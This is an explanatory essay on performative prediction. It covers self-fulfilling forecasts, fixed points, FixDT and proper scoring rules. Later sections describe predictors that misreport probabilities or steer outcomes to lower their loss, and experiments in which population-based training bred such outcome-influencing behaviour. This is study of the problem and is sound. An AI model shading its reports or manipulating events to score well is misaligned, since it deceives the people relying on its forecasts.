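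### Does rational belief aim at accuracy?

Carr agrees that beliefs should match the world rather than change it, but thinks this undermines the accuracy-first programme. Her main example has the same structure as Bob's leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you'll manage it. Before hearing this, your credence in success, conditional on such a link, was 0.5, so conditionalization requires a credence of 0.5 now. But only 0 and 1 guarantee perfect accuracy, so both causal and evidential decision theory rule out 0.5 if accuracy is the only goal.

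Carr gives three reasons to think that 0.5 is permissible. You might have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that you are the sort of person who stays uncertain in these situations. What the teacher said is symmetrical between success and failure. And it would be strange for one body of evidence to support certainty of success and certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

Carr explains that accuracy theorists could argue that conditionalization always maximises expected accuracy because they were using the formula for states. From a prior of 0.5, that formula gives a credence of 0.5 an expected squared error of 0.25, and a credence of 1 an expected squared error of 0.5. But you know that if you adopted a credence of 1, your error would be 0. The formula includes a world the teacher has ruled out, where you fail the handstand despite being certain of success. Carr argues that the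 formula's result cannot be the expected error of a belief you might hold. The formula evaluates an assignment of probabilities as a mathematical object, including in worlds where nobody believes it.

So accuracy theorists must either evaluate credences by what would happen if people had them, and give up conditionalization and probabilism in some cases, or keep these rules and give up the claim that following them is a way of pursuing accuracy. Carr keeps the rules, but says that someone still has to explain why we should follow them. In *Synthese*, Carr (2019) again argues that only a theory that ignores the consequences of belief can vindicate the rules.

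Carr's criticism applies to Richard Pettigrew, who has used several standard principles of decision theory to defend the rules of rational credence. In work with Hannes Leitgeb, he starts from the norm that a person ought to approximate the truth and so minimise her inaccuracy. Carr replies that a person who followed this norm in the handstand case would make herself certain, one way or the other. The norm seems to support Pettigrew's rules only if we ignore the effects beliefs can have.

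Joyce has tried to avoid the dilemma by separating acts from states, as Konek and Levinstein do. In his analogy, as Carr reports it, causal decision theorists can recommend taking a pill that turns people into one-boxers even though they think one-boxing is irrational. Similarly, it could be wise to adopt a credence that is irrational to hold. Carr thinks this is at least plausible for credences that break the laws of probability, but it doesn't help with the handstand case. If you make yourself certain of success, your new credence is coherent and accurate, and the only thing wrong with it is how you arrived at it. Konek and Levinstein's test has the same limitation, since a jump from 0.5 to 1 passes it. Conditionalization forbids the jump because, unlike a test of present fit, it depends on the prior.

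Konek and Levinstein answer the charge that they have abandoned accuracy with an analogy about birthday presents. If all that matters is that your partner gets what she wants, you could buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. Someone who pays attention to what she already wants may get a worse match, but is better at finding good presents. They argue that the rules of rational belief are likewise good ways to get accuracy by fitting beliefs to the world, though not by every possible means. The analogy makes their formula easier to interpret as a measure of how well a set of credences depicts the world as it is now. But it doesn't fully answer Carr, who asks why someone who cares about accuracy should ignore a reliable way to get more of it.

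Another possible defence is that the old dominance argument rules out only credences that do worse as a matter of logic, while the link between confidence and handstands is just a fact about the world. Carr replies that some links between a belief and its accuracy are logical too. If your credence in a statement is 0.7, then full confidence that your credence is 0.7 is accurate as a matter of logic. Yet the dominance rule permits you to doubt that your credence is 0.7, and even to be certain of something while being certain that you don't believe it.

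### Beliefs that undermine themselves

A belief can also make itself false. The *Counterfactualism Handout*, which traces this observation to William James, describes a speaker giving a job talk. Past experience suggests that he finishes on time only when he doesn't believe that he will. His evidence now suggests that he doesn't believe it and so will finish on time, but if he comes to believe that he will, he won't.

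Michael Caie (2013) studied a sharper case, a sentence that is true exactly when a person's credence in it is below one half. If her credence is 0.3, the sentence is true and she should be certain of it, but if it is 0.8, the sentence is false and she should reject it. Suppose she has credence x in the sentence and 1 − x in its negation, as the laws of probability require. Her total squared error is then smallest when x is one half, where it equals 0.5. But at one half the sentence is false and its negation is true, so she could reduce her error to 0.25 by raising her credence in the negation to 1. Her credences would then add up to 1.5. Caie concluded that rational people should sometimes break the laws of probability.

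Accuracy has a serious drawback here. A person with credence 0.5 in the sentence and credence 1 in its negation would regard 50 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and a dollar as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is false. Buying both would cost her $1.50 and pay her at most $1. Coherent credences would avoid this loss, but they become unstable in self-undermining cases as soon as the person notices what they are, so Carr thinks neither option is attractive in such cases. She therefore puts more weight on the handstand case, where a credence of 0.5 seems perfectly reasonable.

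Carr credits Catrin Campbell-Moore with pointing out another difficulty. The ordinary dominance rule compares options across states of the world that are independent of the options. Here, a state must be described in enough detail to determine how accurate each credence is. But a description that includes the truth value of Caie's sentence also restricts which credences the person can have, so states and options are no longer independent. Showing that Caie's incoherent credences dominate the coherent ones therefore requires a better way to divide up the possibilities. One way Carr considers is to use states that specify what would be true under each credence, which again relies on counterfactuals.

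Konek and Levinstein accept that no credence is rational in the variant of Alice's promotion, which has the same structure as Caie's sentence. They compare it to a practical case in which Betsy can push either of two buttons to deposit money in her account, but the buttons detect her preferences, and whichever one she prefers pays less. She can't have a rational preference, and they blame her situation rather than the theory of rationality. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues instead that a person should suspend judgment about such a sentence. Bengio and colleagues' scaffold can do that, but Q can't.

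Logical induction, a method Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, offers another response. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them daily, like prices in a market. The prices must not let any trader with an efficient strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below one half", with a new version for each day. Traders could profit by buying if the prices stayed clearly below one half, since the sentences would then be true, and by selling if the prices stayed clearly above. So the prices approach one half. Each day's price is still slightly above or below one half, but traders cannot exploit arbitrarily small differences because their orders must vary continuously with the price.

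This gives the sentence a definite price, but the sentence is still either true or false each day, so a price near one half has a squared error of about 0.25. The price of the negation also approaches one half, which brings the total error to about 0.5. A logical inductor is therefore less accurate here than Caie's incoherent credences would be.

### Facts that depend on what we believe

Garrabrant drew a general lesson from such sentences in the post *Bayesian Probability Is for Things That Are Space-like Separated from You* (2018). He pictures the world as a network with arrows from each fact to the facts it influences, and the reasoner as one point in it. She observes the facts that influence her, which are in her past, and at least partly controls the facts she influences, which are in her future. The rest are "space-like separated" from her, a term from physics for events that cannot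 affect each other. According to Garrabrant, the standard justification for Bayesian probability is that anyone who reasons differently could improve her predictions in every possible world. That justification assumes that believing something has no effect on whether it is true, so it doesn't apply to the facts a person controls. He suggests that this may be why logical inductors do not seem entirely Bayesian.

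One commenter called the post "completely wrong at all levels". In his view, the theorems behind probability theory do not involve time. He had studied Cox's theorem, which shows that probability is the only extension of ordinary logic to uncertain statements that meets certain requirements. He also argued that Bayesian reasoning can handle a fact that depends on an agent's beliefs by including the agent in the model, and that our beliefs do not affect most of the future, such as the date on which the Sun engulfs the Earth.

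The appeal to Cox's theorem is a good reply to part of Garrabrant's argument, because a justification based on logic does not compare errors across worlds and so doesn't need those worlds to be independent of belief. Including the agent in the model also works well for an outside observer, who can estimate Alice's credence that she will be promoted, work out how the boss will react, and arrive at an ordinary probability. But when Alice does the same for herself, her model has to contain the credence she is trying to settle. In the milder version of her case, this gives x = 1 − x for her credence x, so x is one half. In Bob's case it gives x = x, which every number satisfies, and for Caie's sentence the equation has no solution. So the commenter is right that the laws of probability still apply to facts that depend on belief, but in some cases they leave open what to believe or rule out every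 answer.

Another commenter gave an example from a prediction game played at workshops. The organisers told players that the best strategy was always to write down their true probability. Players could break the game by setting up a market on whether the last bet in that same market would be under 50 percent. Their written bets then determined the outcome, whatever they privately thought.

### Reporting a belief

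The workshop example involves an announcement, which the debate about credences mostly leaves out. Suppose the children in the summerhouse can't read Emily's mind but can hear her, and they respond to the credence she announces. She can then believe what she sees, announce that the lawn is empty, and correctly expect all ten to come out. Her beliefs would have no error, but only because she lied, so the conflict between honesty and accuracy moves from her beliefs to what she says.

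Direction of fit does little to settle what she should announce. Even if having a credence is not an act, announcing one has effects, and on Konek and Levinstein's own account we should judge acts by their effects. If the announcement changes the event, as with the ferry's timetable, she has no single credence for it to match, so we can't judge it by its fit with her belief either. The *Counterfactualism Handout* mentions a proposal by Barnett (2023) that people may assert whatever would be sufficiently likely to be true if they asserted it. To follow this rule, a speaker has to predict the effects of each possible announcement.

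## When announcing a probability changes it

To follow Barnett's rule, a speaker needs to know how the chance of an event depends on what she announces. The reaction function f(q) gives the chance of the event once people have heard the report q. For an ordinary weather forecast, f is constant, because rain doesn't depend on what anyone says. A report is self-consistent if f(q) = q, meaning that it is still right after people have heard it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f.

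Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the figure is below 0.5, depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance of failure is 0.05. If it is 0.5 or higher, enough of them withdraw their savings to raise the chance to 0.95. The published figure matches the resulting chance only if it is 0.05 or 0.95. If the forecaster publishes 0.3, for example, depositors stay calm and the chance is 0.05.

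Both answers have the same expected squared error, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose one forecaster published 0.05 for each of a hundred such banks and another published 0.95 for each of a hundred others. About 5 banks would fail in the first group and about 95 in the second, and both forecasters would have excellent records.

With the reaction reversed, a regulator ignores any reported probability below 0.5, and the bank's chance of failure stays at 0.9. If the report is 0.5 or above, the regulator rescues the bank and the chance falls to 0.1. No report is self-consistent, and even the best ones, at 0.5 or just below it, miss by about 0.4. Alice had the same problem when her boss would promote her only if her credence was below one half.

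### Why reporting the posterior is not enough

The predictor's own probability that the bank will fail depends on what it expects itself to say, so simply reporting that probability doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to saying 0.05 and 0.4 to saying 0.95. Before it answers, it correctly calculates the probability that the bank will fail as 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41. But if it announces 0.41, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure becomes 0.05.

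The 0.41 is an average over two possible announcements, neither of which is 0.41. A predictor that learns it is about to announce 0.41 should therefore revise its probability to 0.05, and if it announces 0.05 instead, it will be right. If it had initially given itself a 0.6 probability of announcing 0.95, it would have calculated 0.59, revised that to 0.95, and also been right. The bank's accounts are the same in both cases, which differ only in the predictor's initial guess about its own output.

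The question "How likely is the bank to fail?" can therefore mean at least three things. Suppose the chance of failure would be 0.10 if nobody published a figure.

| Question | Answer for the bank |
|---|---|
| How likely is failure if nobody hears an answer? | 0.10 |
| How likely is failure before the predictor has settled its answer? | 0.41 |
| How likely is failure once people hear this answer? | 0.05 if the answer is below 0.5, otherwise 0.95 |

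Bengio and colleagues are right that a fully specified query has one correct probability, and every row here has one if we specify the answer people hear. But a depositor who reads the figure wants to know how safe the bank is now that she and others have read it. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody learned its answer, because once someone has read the answer, that supposition is false and the answer describes the wrong world. For example, if the bank had a 0.6 chance of failing without an announcement, publishing that figure would start a run and raise the chance to 0.95. The depositor's question is the one in the last row, which has two self-consistent answers.

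### The dispute over public forecasts

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this problem to the 1928 thesis of the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people who hear a forecast can change their plans and make it false. If the forecaster corrects for their reaction, people will react to the corrected forecast too, and it isn't obvious that the corrections ever end.

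Two replies published in 1954 showed that under certain conditions some forecast remains correct after its publication. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the market for a typical commodity. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises the argument with the equation p = R(P), where P is the published prediction and p is what then happens. A published prediction P* is correct when R(P*) = P*.

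For example, suppose farmers plant more onions when they expect a higher price, so that if they expect e dollars a sack, the harvest sells for 12 − 0.5e. If they hear no forecast, they expect last year's price of 10 dollars, and the price turns out to be 7. An economist who keeps her forecast private should therefore predict 7. If she publishes 7 and the farmers believe her, they plant less and the price is 8.50. A higher published forecast always lowers the price, but there is still one forecast that is correct after the farmers react to it. If she publishes 8, the price is 12 − 4 = 8.

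For a single probability, some q satisfies f(q) = q whenever f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The difference f(q) − q is at least zero at q = 0, because a probability can't be negative, and at most zero at q = 1, because a probability can't exceed one. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero for some q from 0 to 1, and at that point f(q) = q. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to many quantities at once by showing that any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex region into itself has a fixed point.

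The proof does not cover the reversed bank because f(q) − q jumps from about 0.4 to −0.4 at q = 0.5 and is never zero. If the regulator responded gradually instead, so that the chance of failure fell linearly from 0.9 at a report of 0.45 to 0.1 at a report of 0.55, then a report of 0.5 would be self-consistent. However, a small change in the report would change the chance of failure much more, since a report of 0.51 would lower it to 0.42.

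The mathematician John D. Barrow rejected Simon's proof in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, arguing that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete systems such as choices. Each depositor either withdraws her savings or doesn't, but f gives the chance of the overall outcome, which can vary smoothly if people have different thresholds and the forecaster is unsure what they are. Barrow's objection is stronger when many decisions depend on one threshold. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off. Because only students below the cut-off get this help, the reaction function jumps there.

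Even when f is continuous, rounding can remove the exact solution. Suppose f(q) = 0.85 − 0.8q. The only self-consistent report is 0.85/1.8 = 0.4722..., with the 2 repeating. A predictor limited to two decimals can report 0.47, which makes the chance 0.474, or 0.48, which makes it 0.466. Neither matches exactly, though the smaller error, 0.004, hardly matters here. In general, if f falls linearly with slope −k and permitted reports are s apart, the best report can be wrong by up to (1 + k)s/2. That is 0.009 in this example, but 0.045 for the gradual regulator, whose line has a slope of −8. Designers therefore have to decide how much error they will tolerate before they can say whether an answer is self-consistent.

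The theorem also doesn't give a forecaster a way to find the right figure. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster would have to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe her. Suppose the onion farmers only half trust the economist, and expect the average of her forecast and last year's price. If she publishes 8, they expect 9 and the price is 7.50. The correct public forecast is now 7.60. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless predictions rely on a very narrow class of data.

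Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes the assumption that forecasters know how far people believe them. In it, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If a significant share of people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker, her main obstacle is credibility, because an announcement that people fully believe coordinates them and so can be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible.

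Heitzig writes that the trouble with self-consistency is "not existence but multiplicity". Continuity guarantees at least one self-consistent answer but doesn't limit how many there are. In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes her chance of success 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. An answer of 0.8 is also self-consistent, but unstable. The bank has a similar unstable answer if its depositors react gradually. Suppose the chance of failure rises in a straight line from 0.05 at a report of 0.45 to 0.95 at a report of 0.55. Then 0.5 is also self-consistent, but a report of 0.51 raises the chance to 0.59, and a report of 0.59 raises it to 0.95.

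### Finding an answer by retraining

In practice, developers rarely know the reaction function. They release a model, collect data on what happens, and train it again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied where this process leads in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a lender that charges high interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. They call a model performatively stable if no other model in its class would have a lower expected loss on the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on those data gives the same model back. For a single probability scored by squared error, this condition is again f(q) = q.

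Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin whose chance of heads shifts towards the prediction. In one version, with numbers chosen for simplicity, a prediction of q makes the chance 0.6 + 0.2q. A developer who starts with a report of 0.5 finds that 70 percent of flips come up heads, so the next model reports 0.7. The frequency is then 74 percent, then 74.8, and the reports approach 0.75, which is stable. A report of 0.83 would have a slightly lower expected loss because it makes the coin more predictable, even though the chance of heads would then be only 0.77. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, and if the data change little enough when the model changes. Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge.

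The two banks show what can happen when the failure rate jumps as the report changes. For the original bank, a developer who starts with a report of 0.3 sees 5 percent of such banks fail, retrains the model to report 0.05, and stays there. One who starts at 0.6 sees 95 percent fail and stays at 0.95. Both models are performatively stable, and neither developer will find any error when checking the model against the data. For the reversed bank, retraining changes a first report of 0.3 to 0.9, then 0.1, then 0.9 again, and the reports keep alternating.

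Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that a forecaster can do better than this even when the reaction jumps. His method treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before picking the outcome. Existing algorithms keep forecasts right on average against any such opponent by choosing each new forecast so that past errors on similar forecasts cancel out. An opponent who moves second can imitate any reaction, so the forecaster doesn't need to know f or assume that it is continuous. After n rounds, the final predictor answers each query by randomly picking one of the n forecasting rules it used in those rounds. Its average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

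A predictor has to randomise when no self-consistent answer exists. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, likewise distinguish deterministic methods, which rely on fixed points, from methods that randomise. For the reversed bank, a predictor could announce 0.49 half the time and 0.50 the other half. Its average report would be about 0.5, and about half of the banks would fail, so it would look well calibrated. But a depositor who hears 0.49 would be misled, because her bank has a 0.9 chance of failing. The errors cancel only when the two announcements are averaged together. The predictor passes every test that varies continuously with the announced figure if the two figures are close enough together, but anyone who sorted the announcements by their exact figures would see the errors.

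Perdomo also points out that calibrated predictions can be poor ones. In his example, the chance of an event is 0.01 above the report if the report is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise, so no single report matches the chance it produces. A predictor that mixes 0.5 with a figure just above it is calibrated, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, as bad as that of any fixed report. Always reporting 0 would give an error of only 0.01. His method also needs many similar cases to learn from, so it would help much more with loan applicants than with a single possible central bank failure.

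### A device that defeats every prediction

The reversed bank can still fail by bad luck, whether the forecast is reassuring or worrying. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a box with a red light and a green light, where luck plays no part in what it does. The box flashes red if it is given the prediction that it will flash green, and green if it is given the prediction that it will flash red. Such a box is easy to build, and a few lines of code could do the same thing.

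In 1965 Michael Scriven asked how this box could exist in a deterministic world, a puzzle Karl Popper had anticipated. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and could therefore foresee the whole future. If this intelligence had to tell the box its prediction, it would be wrong every time. Part of Ismael's answer is that nothing inside the universe could have all that information. But she also explains that more information about the past would not help, because the prediction is one of the causes of the flash. The predictor therefore has to predict its own prediction, and each time it does so it has a reason to change it, however much time and computing power it has.

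An observer who keeps her prediction hidden from the box doesn't have this problem. She sees someone type "green" into the box and correctly expects red. A pure predictor can do the same if it is asked what the box would do after receiving a particular prediction, and nobody passes its answer to the box. The only question without a correct answer is what the box will do after receiving the predictor's answer to that same question, so the scaffold should decline to answer it.

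Whether any report is self-consistent depends on how the box handles probabilities. If it treats any report of 0.5 or more as a prediction of green, no report is self-consistent. If it instead flashes green with a chance of 1 − q, where q is the reported probability of green, a report of 0.5 is correct, though it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which light will come on. The second box has a self-consistent report because its chance of flashing green varies continuously with q, but someone who builds a box to thwart predictors can choose a rule that isn't continuous.

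Ismael also considers the opposite kind of question. If an oracle is asked what it is about to display in reply to that same question, any answer it displays will be true. She argues that if the display affects other things, the oracle can choose the answer whose effects it prefers. She thinks human decisions are also predictions that make themselves true. If you decide to go for a walk, you can then expect to go for one, without having needed any evidence beforehand.

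### Deciding as selecting a belief

In 2023 Abram Demski described a decision theory based on a similar idea, FixDT (fixed-point decision theory). The agent starts with a function b, which takes any probabilities the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities that would be right if it adopted them. The agent must adopt probabilities p that are still right once adopted, so b(p) = p. If several sets of probabilities qualify, it must adopt the one with the highest expected utility.

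Ordinary actions become a special case of predictions that affect their own outcomes. Suppose an engineer wires a robot so that its motor runs whenever the robot assigns more than a 75% probability to the motor running. The robot can then start the motor by being confident that it will start, and keep it off by being confident that it won't. Either belief would turn out to be correct, so the robot adopts whichever has better results. Its actions are just the parts of the world that depend on its beliefs, so it has no separate list of actions.

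Preferences matter in FixDT only when more than one belief is self-consistent. If nothing in the world responds to the agent's beliefs, b returns the same probabilities whatever they are, so only one belief is self-consistent and the agent's utilities have no influence on it. The onion forecast also has only one self-consistent answer, 8 dollars, even though the farmers respond to the forecast. When a predictor's number goes straight to the public, f plays the role of b, and in the original bank example more than one probability is self-consistent. An agent that wanted the bank to survive would settle on 0.05 and one that had bet on its collapse would settle on 0.95, and neither would have to believe or say anything false.

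Demski is pessimistic about whether an agent could learn b from experience. Suppose a predictor always reports 0.95 and sees 95 percent of such banks fail. The true theory is that depositors are reacting to the report. A rival theory is that 95 percent of these banks would fail whatever anyone published. Both theories fit the data equally well, so the predictor may never discover that 0.05 would also have been accurate. Publishing 0.05 would show which theory is true, but a predictor that believes the rival theory and only makes reports it considers accurate will never publish it.

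A forecast that leads to a good outcome can also be hard to maintain. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs. It publishes only forecasts it expects to be accurate, and if several would be, it picks the one with the fewest runs. But there are always about 5 percent more runs than it forecasts, so each time it raises the forecast to correct the error, it causes more runs. The executives consider cutting every forecast by 10 percent. Demski objects that the figures would no longer be real probabilities, and that viewers could learn to add the 10 percent back.

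A pure predictor can try to meet FixDT's first requirement, which only concerns accuracy, but it has no utilities with which to apply the second. When several answers are self-consistent, something else must select one, such as the predictor's initial guess about its own output, the report it started from in training, or a rule written into the scaffold. None of these has to involve choosing an answer for its consequences. For example, a program that starts from 0.10, the chance of failure if nobody hears a forecast, and repeatedly applies f will reach 0.05 without considering whether it would be better for the bank to survive. If the chance without a forecast were 0.6, the same program would reach 0.95 and the bank would probably fail, even though announcing 0.05 would also have been accurate and would probably have saved it. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any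 selection rule that leaves it some discretion, and he would have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead.

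## How scoring and training can make a predictor favour some outcomes

A program can settle on one of several self-consistent answers without comparing their effects. But developers also grade a predictor's answers, and the grading can reward unintended effects of those answers. Proper scoring rules encourage honest predictions only if the prediction does not affect the event being predicted. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this condition holds, and that McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956.

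Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability q that a fundraising appeal will reach its target, and readers give more when success looks likely. The chance of success is f(q) = 0.2 + 0.7q, so it is 0.2 if the paper publishes 0 and 0.9 if it publishes 1. The only self-consistent report, where the published probability equals the resulting chance of success, is the solution to q = 0.2 + 0.7q, which is about 0.667.

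If the appeal succeeds, a report of q has a squared error of (1 − q)², and if it fails, the error is q². The expected loss is therefore

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = 0.2 + 0.3q − 0.4q².

As with any forecast, this loss is the sum of the event's own uncertainty, f(q)(1 − f(q)), and the squared gap between the report and the chance. A weather forecaster can change only the gap, but the newspaper can change both because its report affects the event's chance.

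| Report | Chance of success | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from the gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 0.375 | 0.46 | 0.249 | 0.008 | 0.256 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

Reporting 1 is wrong by ten percentage points, but it has less than half the loss of the honest report because it makes the appeal much more predictable. Even reporting 0 gives a lower loss than the honest report. Emily's denial of the child on the lawn helped her in the same way, but she needed ten other children to gain from, whereas the newspaper gains on the same statement it misreports.

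A weaker reaction produces a smaller distortion. If f(q) = 0.56 + 0.2q, the self-consistent report is 0.7, with a loss of 0.210. The best report is 0.767, which raises the chance to 0.713 and has a loss of 0.207. In general, if the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1 and f is smooth, the slope of the expected loss must be zero there, which gives

q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − ½),

where f′(q) is the rate at which the chance changes with the report. So an honest report can be the best one only if the chance has stopped reacting at that point or the report is exactly one half.

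### How far the best report strays

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied forecasters who know their reaction function and report whatever maximises their expected score. The researchers found that no strictly proper scoring rule always makes a self-consistent answer score best. For any such rule and any set of probabilities that excludes 0 and 1, there is a reaction function for which those probabilities are the only self-consistent answer but another answer scores better. This is true even if the chance always moves by less than the report.

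These cases are common. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability one no report short of certainty is both self-consistent and optimal. For squared error, this follows from the formula above, because a random curve has almost no chance of being flat exactly where it meets the line f(q) = q.

They also limit how wrong the best report can be. Let L be the steepest slope of f. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, the gap between the best report and the resulting chance is at most L/2. If L is below 1, the best report is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the self-consistent one. When L is 0.2, these limits are 0.1 and 0.125. Simulations with straight-line reactions reached both limits for slopes up to 0.5, where the gap can be 0.25. With steeper slopes the gap shrinks, because reports can't go below 0 or above 1. In the newspaper example,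 where the slope is 0.7, the gap is therefore 0.1 rather than 0.35.

For events with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reactions and solved 948 of them within the time allowed. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the reported list of probabilities and the true one. The average error was 0.100, and a quarter of the reports were wrong by more than 0.138. The average distance from the self-consistent answer was 0.152. How strongly the world reacted mattered less than where the self-consistent answer lay. These are toy worlds, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real forecast would go wrong, but they show that large errors can occur without a carefully chosen example.

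For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows the maximum slope can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as she likes, but the rule will penalise mistakes near some probabilities far more heavily than near others. With a slope of 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01 on the same distance measure, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proof penalises a small mistake near two thirds about 360 times as heavily as one near one half. A model trained this way might be poor at predicting even chances. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan had earlier found, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation,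 and had constructed a class of rules that avoids this in a model of yes-or-no predictions with audits.

A rule that guarantees nearly honest reports can still favour some outcomes. In the original bank example, publishing 0.05 and publishing 0.95 had the same expected loss. If a bank run made failure 99 percent likely, an honest report of 0.99 would have an expected loss of 0.0099, against 0.0475 for an honest report of 0.05. A predictor that maximised its score would then publish 0.99 and start the run, and its forecast would be accurate. Under squared error, an honest report has a lower expected loss when the outcome is closer to certain, whether the bank is likely to fail or survive.

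### Where the incentive enters training

A predictor trained with a score may not learn to maximise it. The result depends on whether training accounts for the effect of the predictor's report on the outcome.

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, in which a program calculates how a small change to each adjustable number in the network would affect the loss, then moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. Ordinary training treats the recorded outcomes as fixed during this calculation. For the newspaper's model, the average slope of the loss is then 2(q − f(q)) = 0.6q − 0.4, which moves the report towards 0.667 from either side. If a developer instead builds a simulation of the readers and runs the calculation through it, the calculation includes the report's effect on donations, and the slope becomes 0.3 − 0.8q. The report then rises to 1 if it starts above 0.375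 and falls to 0 if it starts below.

Repeated retraining on real outcomes works like the ordinary calculation. As with the biased coin, the newspaper's reports would approach the self-consistent one, and the developer would never find out that a report of 1 would have had a lower loss. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods of this type, which improve the report while holding the outcome's distribution fixed. With these methods, the score doesn't affect which of several self-consistent answers is selected.

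The incentive to influence outcomes can return when a developer picks among finished models, even if gradient descent did not reward influence in training them. Suppose she has saved two checkpoints, copies of a model from different stages of training. One reports a 0.67 chance of success and the other 0.95. She tries each in a different set of towns and keeps the one with the lower error. The first has an expected loss of 0.221. The second raises the chance of success to 0.865 and has an expected loss of 0.124, so she keeps it even though it exaggerates. Had she tested both on old appeals, two thirds of which had succeeded, the first would have had the lower loss, at 0.222 compared with 0.302.

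Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists further ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence. Competition could act like the developer's trial if customers move to the forecasting company with the best record. A model could also search internally over possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score, whether its designers built in the search or it emerged during training. Or a model trained only on historical data, where its answers affected nothing, could learn a general habit of seeking high scores and apply it once deployed where it can influence events.

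### Early experiments

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing only the training method could bring out such an incentive. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, population-based training replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then randomly alters settings such as the learning rate.

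In the simplest test, a predictor guesses two quantities at each step. Both are random with an average of zero, so under squared error the best guesses are 0 and 0. But if the second guess is above 0.5, the first quantity will be exactly zero at the next step. If both quantities have a variance of 1, a second guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the loss now, on average, and removes 1 from the loss at the next step. A predictor that guesses this way gives a less accurate answer now and makes the next step easier to predict.

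Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to favour some outcomes over others. With population-based training and a large population, they often did, especially when the intervals between replacements were short. In both cases they only made predictions, and the loss function was plain squared error.

Another test used a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by one point. Constant defection therefore averages −½ per step, and constant cooperation averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so the agent should have learned to defect. It did so with ordinary training, but it often cooperated with population-based training.

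This happened even when the replacements took place after every step, so that selection had no longer a time horizon than the agent did. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, and is receiving the reward for it. They supported this with results from a different algorithm, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. In three of five runs it went on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Its estimates did not separate what cooperation causes from what it is evidence of. Causal and evidential decision theory differ over this distinction, but no one had given the algorithm either theory.

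One remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. This brought the results of both tests close to normal, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news service, where the recommended articles changed readers' interests and affected which readers stayed. In that simulation, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately sooner, but it also changed the readers faster. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60 percent accurate.

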